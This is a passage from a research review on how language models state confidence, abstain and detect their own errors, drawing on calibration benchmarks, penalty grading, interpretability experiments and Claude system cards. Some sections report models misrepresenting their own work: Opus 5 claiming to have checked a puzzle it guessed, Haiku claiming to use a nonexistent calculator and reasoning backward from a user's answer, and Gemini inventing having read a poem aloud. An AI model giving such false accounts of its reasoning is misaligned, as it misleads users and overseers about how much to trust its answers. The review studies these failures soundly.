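The mix of questions probably makes the models look better at spotting their errors than they are. A model that states 99% for every calculation and 25% for every question about a kiosk will score well overall, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish wrong calculations from right ones. Error probes have the same problem, since a probe can score well just by detecting unfamiliar topics.

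On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

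### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Calibration can be much worse on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them, using web searches, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false form.

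The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, with proofs checked in the Lean language. Its average forecast had been a 61.7% chance of success, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

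The forecasts had an ECE of 0.513 but an AUROC of 0.714. Dividing every forecast by six would have made their average match the model's success rate without changing the AUROC. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first.

With only nine successes, though, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be close to chance. Several of the solved problems were also closely related, which further weakens the evidence. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a promising first step for a nearly complete proof. For its one 90% forecast, it reduced the problem to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

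The way the list was made exaggerates the overconfidence. A model whose estimates are right on average can still overestimate its chances on some problems and underestimate them on others. If it picks only problems with high estimates, it will pick many that it overestimated. The study also leaves out every problem the model thought it would probably fail to solve. This selection can't explain the whole 51-point gap, but it means the gap doesn't represent the model's calibration on mathematics in general. The estimates were also forecasts of success, which may be less accurate than a model's confidence in an answer it has already written.

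### Small models that are almost always certain

Some small models' stated confidence hardly varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, using a short prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. The model reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. Cacioli had earlier found that other instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence for over 90% of their answers.

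Such a model is overconfident by roughly 40 points, and its confidence is nearly useless for finding errors. Other signals from the same model did much better on the same questions:

| Signal in Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.55 |
| Entropy at the first token | 0.70 |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.62–0.84 |

The model's activations and token probabilities therefore contain information about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence. Explaining why requires understanding how models produce the confidence they state.

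Model size may not fully explain the difference between Gemma and the best models in ConfidenceBench. The ConfidenceBench prompt explained what 25, 50 and 100 meant, while Cacioli's prompt was minimal, and the questions also differed.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading tests, with one point for a right answer and none otherwise, discourages this because a guess might earn the point. Developers who choose models by their scores on these tests will tend to favour models that guess.

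Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost points and to tell the model how many. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

which is positive only when q is above 75%. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, three-point penalty |
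|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives nine. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions, because whether a model should answer depends on it. Someone looking for ideas may want every answer that is more likely than not to be correct, while a pharmacist may want only answers that are almost certainly correct. They also want the rule added to existing benchmarks, because they think a few special tests for hallucination would achieve little while most other tests still reward guessing.

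Usefully, the rule never requires a model to state a number. A researcher can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. But the rule can't give a model knowledge it lacks. If a model is right 70% of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right, its best strategy at a threshold of 75% is to abstain on every question.

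It is less clear how much of today's guessing comes from grading. The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compare them. They also show that a base model will produce errors before anyone grades it, so grading is a more plausible explanation for why guessing survives later training than for why errors first appear.

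### Abstention in recent Claude models

Some developers now report scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models must answer without a web search. Anthropic subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which is equivalent to the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. The table also shows what the same answers would have scored with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer. The share of right answers is approximate for every model except Sonnet 5, because it is calculated from the published net score and error rate.

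| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score with three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 35.0% | 16% | 0.14 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 30.3% | 18% | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 21.2% | 21% | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Sonnet 5 ranks last of the five models when only right answers count. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it moves ahead of Sonnet 4.6, and with a three-point penalty it also passes Opus 4.6. Under the three-point rule, every model except Mythos 5 would have scored higher by never answering. The models might have abstained more if they had been told about the penalty, so the last column shows how much the grading rule affects the scores, not how the models would behave under it.

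Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 have almost the same error rate, but Opus 4.8 abstained on about half of the questions it did not answer correctly, while Mythos 5 abstained on only about a fifth and guessed wrongly on the rest. Mythos 5 makes few errors because it answers more questions correctly, rather than because it is better at detecting when it lacks the answer. Sonnet 5 also abstained in half of such cases, but Anthropic says that something went wrong in the second half of the model's training run, so its caution may not have been intended.

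Two later releases continued in the direction of answering more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives it 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 and a 6% higher rate of hallucination. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gave Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57. It abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same, so if the two models know roughly the same facts, the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right. (Scores from different cards are not comparable. Mythos 5 scored 0.53 in the June card and above 0.57 in the September one.)

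None of these results includes a confidence for each answer, so they don't directly measure calibration or discrimination. They also miss cases in which a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer. Anthropic found a surprising number of these when it reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. In one, while reasoning about a cube-folding puzzle, the model noted that the typical answer to such puzzles was B and that, without a clearer picture, it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the edges, as though it had checked.

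A user who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Most of the cases Anthropic found involved mathematics, and they came from training, where confident guesses may earn rewards. In monitored internal use, Anthropic found answers that seriously misrepresented the computation behind them in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Opus 5 was nearly perfect on a test of whether it would read the documentation for an unfamiliar command before running it, which suggests that a model can act carefully without being candid about how sure it is.

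### Rewarding accurate confidence

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, training could instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 90% gives 0.33.

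On its own, however, the Brier score has an absurd solution. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and score perfectly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues therefore combine it with a reward for correctness:

reward = y − (p − y)²

If a model states its true chance q of being right, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². This increases with q, so the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For a randomly guessed birthday, stating an honest confidence of 0.3% gives an expected reward of almost exactly zero, while stating 90% gives about −0.8.

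The penalty rule teaches a model when to abstain, whereas the reward of Damani and colleagues teaches it to state its confidence in each guess, so the user or developer can decide which guesses to ignore. Under their reward, a guess with honestly stated confidence never has a negative expected value, so a model has no reason to abstain if abstaining earns zero. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

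### A failed experiment and a later variant

Cacioli tried a simpler method, training Gemma 3 4B on examples of suitable confidence. He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that target. He preregistered the plan, including the results that would make him stop.

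Under the plan, training used only questions for which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn falsehoods. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, which met the plan's criteria for stopping.

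Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do:

| Trivia questions | Before training | Planned training | All 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The model now stated 95% for about half of the new questions and 5% for nearly all the rest. It was right on 77.1% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but both values were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The model probably used these two values almost always because 85% of the training questions had all ten answers right or all ten wrong. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target.

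Cacioli describes the method as compressing the model's consistency into a single statement. But the targets also depend on an answer key, because they are based on how many of the model's answers were right. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target here is 5%. The count itself had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions because the number of right answers in ten attempts naturally predicts whether another attempt is right, but a user without the answer key cannot compute it. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to state which trivia questions it tends to get wrong, not that it can report its own consistency. Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of hard questions.

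The loss of accuracy is another drawback. Accuracy fell by the same amount when the training set left out the wrong answers, so learning from them can't be the main reason for the loss. A developer would want to train the confidence without changing the answers.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Damani and colleagues also report better calibration on kinds of questions outside the training data. In Cacioli's tests, fine-tuning improved Gemma's stated confidence much less on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, than on trivia. AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.535 to 0.616, which is still only moderately better than chance.

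Even this gain is uncertain, because the model's accuracy on MMLU also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%. Two thousand trivia questions probably couldn't have taught it that much about academic subjects. The training had changed how the model wrote its answers, so Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The accuracy figure appears to count only the 470 of 498 answers that this program could read. The model with shuffled targets was meant as a control, but only 66 of its answers were readable. A researcher could test whether the confidence carried over by keeping the model's original answers unchanged and having both versions state only their confidence in them.

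## How a model produces the confidence it states

When a chatbot states 95% confidence, the number could come from the token probabilities of the answer, from a separate evaluation of the answer, or from a tendency to write high numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) looks inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, to find out when the model computes its confidence and what the confidence depends on.

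In the experiment, Gemma first gave short answers to trivia questions. Each question and answer then went into a new prompt, followed by a newline, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". Gemma produces its rating at that last colon, but the most important position is the newline straight after the answer. A transformer position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the newline can't depend on the later request for a rating. If changing them changes the rating, Gemma must already have computed something relevant to its confidence by that point in the prompt.

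### Five interventions on Gemma

To steer Gemma's confidence, the researchers took the difference between its average activations on 25 answers it rated "Almost certain" and 25 it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the difference did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, or at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses its first answer token. It also worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers left that position out of most later experiments because it also carries the answer's content.

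The researchers then used patching, replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This lowered Gemma's confidence to the bottom class on answers it had rated highly. Restoring the original activations at the newline in layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. Restoring the activations at the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, which is nearly guaranteed because the model produces the rating at that position.

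In the ablation experiment, replacing the newline's activations with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25.

To test whether patching worked only because it restored information about the answer's content, the researchers swapped newline activations between unrelated questions. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence, which measured the disruption that any foreign activations would cause. The answer in one trial was irrelevant to the question in the other, so its specific content can't explain the shift, though a general signal such as the familiarity of the topic still could.

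Finally, the researchers blocked attention between positions to see how the information travels. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, because the original had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Most affected layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the newline | about 20% | 22–28 |
| From the newline to the final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
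| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10%, the same as a control | none |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma gathers information about its confidence at the newline, stores it there and retrieves it when asked for a rating. They reject the alternative that Gemma computes confidence only on request.

The evidence for an early signal is strong, because five interventions point to the same position and the same order of layers. It is less clear how much of the rating comes from that signal. With the long prompt, blocking all attention to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% changed. The newline can therefore carry a good part of the information, but other positions also contribute, including some after the request. The prompt also began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had "previously provided", which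 may have led it to evaluate the answer before reaching the request.

The results mostly carried over to Qwen 2.5 7B, to mathematics questions and to Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the swaps produced only a non-significant trend. Ablating the newline had no effect in Magistral, probably because its written reasoning contains the same information in many places.

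### More than token probability, but no more accurate

To find out what the signal contains, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes to predict Gemma's rating. They first used six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. They then added the newline's activations and measured the improvement:

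R²(activations and token probabilities) − R²(token probabilities) = 0.38

The newline's activations explained a further 38% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence beyond what its token probabilities explained, so the stated confidence is not simply a readout of those probabilities. The exact share depends on the probe. In another analysis, with a differently tuned probe, the newline's activations explained about 75% by themselves, compared with about 20% for the colon before the answer. The 38% comes from layer 40, well above the layers where interventions at the newline worked best, so it doesn't measure how much of the rating the newline causes.

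The additional information did not make the ratings more accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. If Gemma's confidence rose whenever an answer had the right form, such as a city for a question about a birthplace, its ratings would vary in ways that token probabilities can't explain, but this would hardly help to find errors. A rating can therefore come from a real internal signal and still be a worse guide to correctness than the average token probability, which any researcher could calculate from the output.

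Kumaran and colleagues call this signal "second-order" confidence, a neuroscience term for an evaluation of a decision that uses partly different information from the decision itself. They leave open whether it is introspection in a stronger sense.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

The gap between internal signals and stated confidence looks larger in smaller models. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, then trained one probe to predict this success rate and another to predict stated confidence. The first probe used activations at the end of a prompt that asked for a solution. The second used a prompt that told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem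 without solving it.

In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in success rates on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in ratings. But the two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

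A small cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because perpendicular probes can still give closely related scores. Suppose one probe uses only the first number in an activation vector, and the other uses only the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are exactly perpendicular. If the two numbers always rise and fall together, the probes will nevertheless agree on every question. In general,

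covariance of the scores = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Cosine similarity ignores Σ.

In a better test, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predict the success rate and removed all of them from the activations. The remaining activations no longer predicted success, but a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its accuracy. This suggests that the ratings had little to do with how well the model would perform. The directions for success and stated confidence were still somewhat related, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between the best-matched combinations.

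The relationship also depends on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates the model's confidence. However, the second prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout. The model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the reasoning can't have caused the change, although the instruction to solve the problem might have.

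Steering showed that the confidence direction affects what the models write. On mathematics problems, it raised Mistral's average confidence rating from 23% to 99%. The researchers found the direction by comparing high and low ratings of the same question after adding different notes to the prompt, including one that told the model to stay below 20 on most problems. These notes changed the prompt's wording, so the comparison does not control for wording, although the researchers say it does. The direction may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound unsure.

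They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model until its average rating matched the target. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. This is useful for a developer, but the improved calibration comes from the probe. Showing the user the probe's estimate would give them the same information without steering.

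### Forecasts with inflated probabilities

Stated confidence can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast real events from news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability.

A probe was trained on activations from late in the model's reasoning to predict whether its forecast would turn out right. The probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for each, but it was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right 44% of the time.

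For this model, a lookup table that changed 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would fix much of the problem without using the model's activations. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated probabilities were not corrected using such data. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, the researchers corrected the stated confidence of a Qwen3 8B model in this way. The corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

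Two general-purpose GLM models also lost information about which forecasts were right:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Rescaling the stated probabilities can't close an AUROC gap. Some of the gap may exist because the probe picked up the answer or a probability that the reasoning had already mentioned. After the researchers removed such cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air (0.11), but for GLM-4.7-Flash it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

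### Do these findings conflict?

At first sight, they do. In Gemma, stated confidence comes from an internal evaluation of the answer. In the smaller models, it seems almost unrelated to an internal signal of accuracy. But the experiments measured different things:

| | Main models | Task | When the model gives its rating | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Trivia | After a finished answer | Whatever predicts or changes the rating |
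| Miao and Ungar | Three models, 7–8B | Mostly mathematics | Before solving the problem | Whatever predicts success |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecasting model, 8B | Future events | After reasoning and answering | Whatever predicts a right forecast |

An internal signal can cause a rating without being accurate, so the Gemma result is compatible with the other two. Gemma's ratings could come from its newline signal even if other information in its activations would have predicted errors better. Rating a finished answer is also a different task from predicting success on an unsolved problem. Kumaran and colleagues found most of the information about Gemma's rating after the answer, and Miao and Ungar's models had no answer to evaluate.

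The findings differ on how strongly stated confidence is related to accuracy. An AUROC of 0.71 means that Gemma's ratings contain a fair amount of information about whether its answers are right, whereas Miao and Ungar found little such information in the ratings they studied. Model size, the task and the missing answer could all contribute to this difference. Researchers could help separate these explanations by having Gemma rate its finished answers, training both kinds of probe at the newline, and comparing the probes' scores as well as their angles.

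Miao and Ungar describe poor stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". This description fits the forecasting model, whose probabilities rank forecasts usefully but are too high. It is less certain in other cases because, as with error probes, a probe's success doesn't show that the model itself could have used the same information.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

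If a model computes confidence internally, it might also use that confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 four-option questions. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first answered them without the option to abstain. The researchers then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option and told the models that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

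In the first round, with four options, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When a fifth option let it abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the others correctly. Its first-round confidence, calculated from the probability of its chosen option, predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did. A ten-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

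Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence predicted correct answers less well than token probabilities did. The models seem to abstain partly based on a kind of certainty that has little to do with accuracy.

To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token before its answer. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

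The change is large, but its meaning is less clear. To make the steering direction, the researchers compared trials in which Gemma strongly preferred a real option to abstaining with trials in which the preference was slight. The direction may therefore just push Gemma towards the real options (1 to 4) and away from abstention (option 5), without representing confidence more generally. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstention to the real options. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

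This may also explain why steering before the answer changed abstention but not Gemma's ratings in the earlier experiments. When abstention is one of the options, the model selects it at the same position where it would select an answer, and it produces a rating only afterwards.

Gemma was not very good at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. It got 59.2% of its answers right when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 53.7% when steered most strongly towards high confidence, which made it answer almost every question. If steering didn't change its choice among the real options, it would have been right on about half of the additional questions, which is not much worse than on those it answered even when steered towards low confidence.

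The researchers also told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, as the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues would require. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. According to a statistical model fitted to its choices, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it would abstain half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

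### Detecting and correcting errors

A model that evaluates its finished answers should be able to catch some of its errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma labeled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The activations at the newline after the answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. Because the newline comes before the instruction to check the answer, much of the verdict seems to form before Gemma receives it. The 0.96 figure measures how well the activations predict Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken.

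To test for a causal role, the researchers again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. They measured the effect with d′, which is 0 when a model's verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and increases as the verdicts distinguish them better. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89.

However, ablating the newline alone had no effect on Gemma's ability to detect errors. Ablating the last token of the answer seriously impaired it, and at some layers ablating both tokens impaired it further. At layer 27, for example, d′ was 0.82 with only the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The two positions apparently carry overlapping information, so the newline is enough to restore much of Gemma's ability to detect errors but isn't necessary for it.

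Gemma then had a second chance to answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. About a third of the changed wrong answers became right, whether or not Gemma had first rejected them. Stated confidence could not predict which corrections would succeed. Activations at the newline predicted this weakly in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.61, and better in Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.77.

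Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the internal signal also encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its answer. An AUROC of 0.61 is limited support for this in Gemma. The prompt for the first attempt also forbade reasoning, while answers on the second attempt often contained some. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning can recover facts that a model fails to recall directly, so part of the improvement may come from the extra text.

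### Shared components for answers and confidence

Most of this evidence suggests that a model's confidence is separate from the process that produced its answer, but Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *SCIURus*. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, to see whether the same parts of a model produce both its answers and its uncertainty.

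They measured uncertainty with a probe that predicts, from the final layer at the end of a question, how often the model will answer correctly. They removed the subject of the question, restored the model's original activations at one location at a time, and measured two quantities: the probability m of the right answer's first token, and the probe's output p. If answers and uncertainty depend on the same components, each restoration should bring back the same proportion of both:

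(m_restored − m_removed) / (m_original − m_removed) = (p_restored − p_removed) / (p_original − p_removed)

This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m on most questions. A second test involved switching off whole attention or MLP layers. The layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

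Some of this overlap is unavoidable. The probe uses the same final vector from which the model computes its first answer token, so damage to that vector is likely to affect both. More importantly, the probe's output is not a confidence that the model states. Gemma's ratings depended mainly on activations after the answer, which Teplica and colleagues did not examine. The components that supply a fact could well help determine how likely the model is to answer correctly, while a later evaluation determines the rating it gives.

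The patching test also left out questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, which excludes the confidently wrong answers that most need explaining. In one excluded case, a model was confidently wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may be following the computation that led to the wrong answer. If so, a single faulty association could produce both the wrong answer and the model's confidence in it.

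### Why a false answer sounded sure

Suppose Gemma gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July and rated the answer "Almost certain". A researcher could replace the activations at the newline after "3 July" with those from answers that Gemma had rated "Unlikely". If the rating fell, but stayed the same when the replacements came from other "Almost certain" answers, the activations at the newline would help to explain the high rating. The researcher would have to test this particular answer, because the published effects are averages and restoring the activations at the newline recovered only about a quarter of Gemma's lost confidence.

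The same experiment can't explain why Gemma chose 3 July, or why it gave a date instead of abstaining, because Gemma computed the activations at the newline after it had written the date.

The wrong answer and Gemma's confidence in it could still have a common cause. In a variant of the error-detection experiment, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers and asked Gemma to check them. Gemma distinguished these from right answers better than it distinguished its own errors, with a d′ of 2.57 compared with 1.67. The prompt described them as a candidate's answers instead of Gemma's own, which may have made Gemma more critical. But Gemma's own errors are also the wrong answers to which it had assigned the highest probability. Whatever made 3 July seem likely when Gemma answered could also make it seem right when Gemma checked. A researcher could test this by weakening the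 suspected association before the answer, keeping "3 July" in the prompt and seeing whether the rating falls.

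## Whether descriptions of internal states can be trusted

When people ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, it generates an explanation. Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in words, which could provide a readable account of what led to an error. Both kinds of text can sound convincing and still be false, so they need checking against other evidence.

### The invented calculator

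"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traces Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy, also examines arithmetic problems that the model worked through in written steps. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. Its attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that it guessed. On another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, which matched its written steps.

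Haiku had no calculator, which is stronger evidence against its claim to have used one than the graph is. Graphs leave out part of the computation, so Haiku may have done more than guess blindly. For example, it could have used the fact that the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's written steps led to the new number. On the square-root problem, changing the suggestion made no difference to the final answer.

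Anyone can run this last test, since it only requires editing the prompt, but it works only if the real cause is in the prompt and someone suspects it. If a model gives a false birthday and then writes that it remembers the date from the person's website, there may be nothing in the prompt to edit.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a similar invention. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written the poem. Gemini replied that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan explain that models imitate the many descriptions of creative work that people have written. Haiku may have invented its calculator for a similar reason, since people who need the cosine of 23,423 use one.

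### Translating activations into words

A natural language autoencoder does not rely on the model's own explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards a close match, measured as the fraction of variance explained:

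FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, R(z) is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of texts and guess what a model would be "thinking" about at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses raised the score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the descriptions. Final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

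Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. In a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions contain real information. They don't show that the descriptions reveal hidden steps, because a model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

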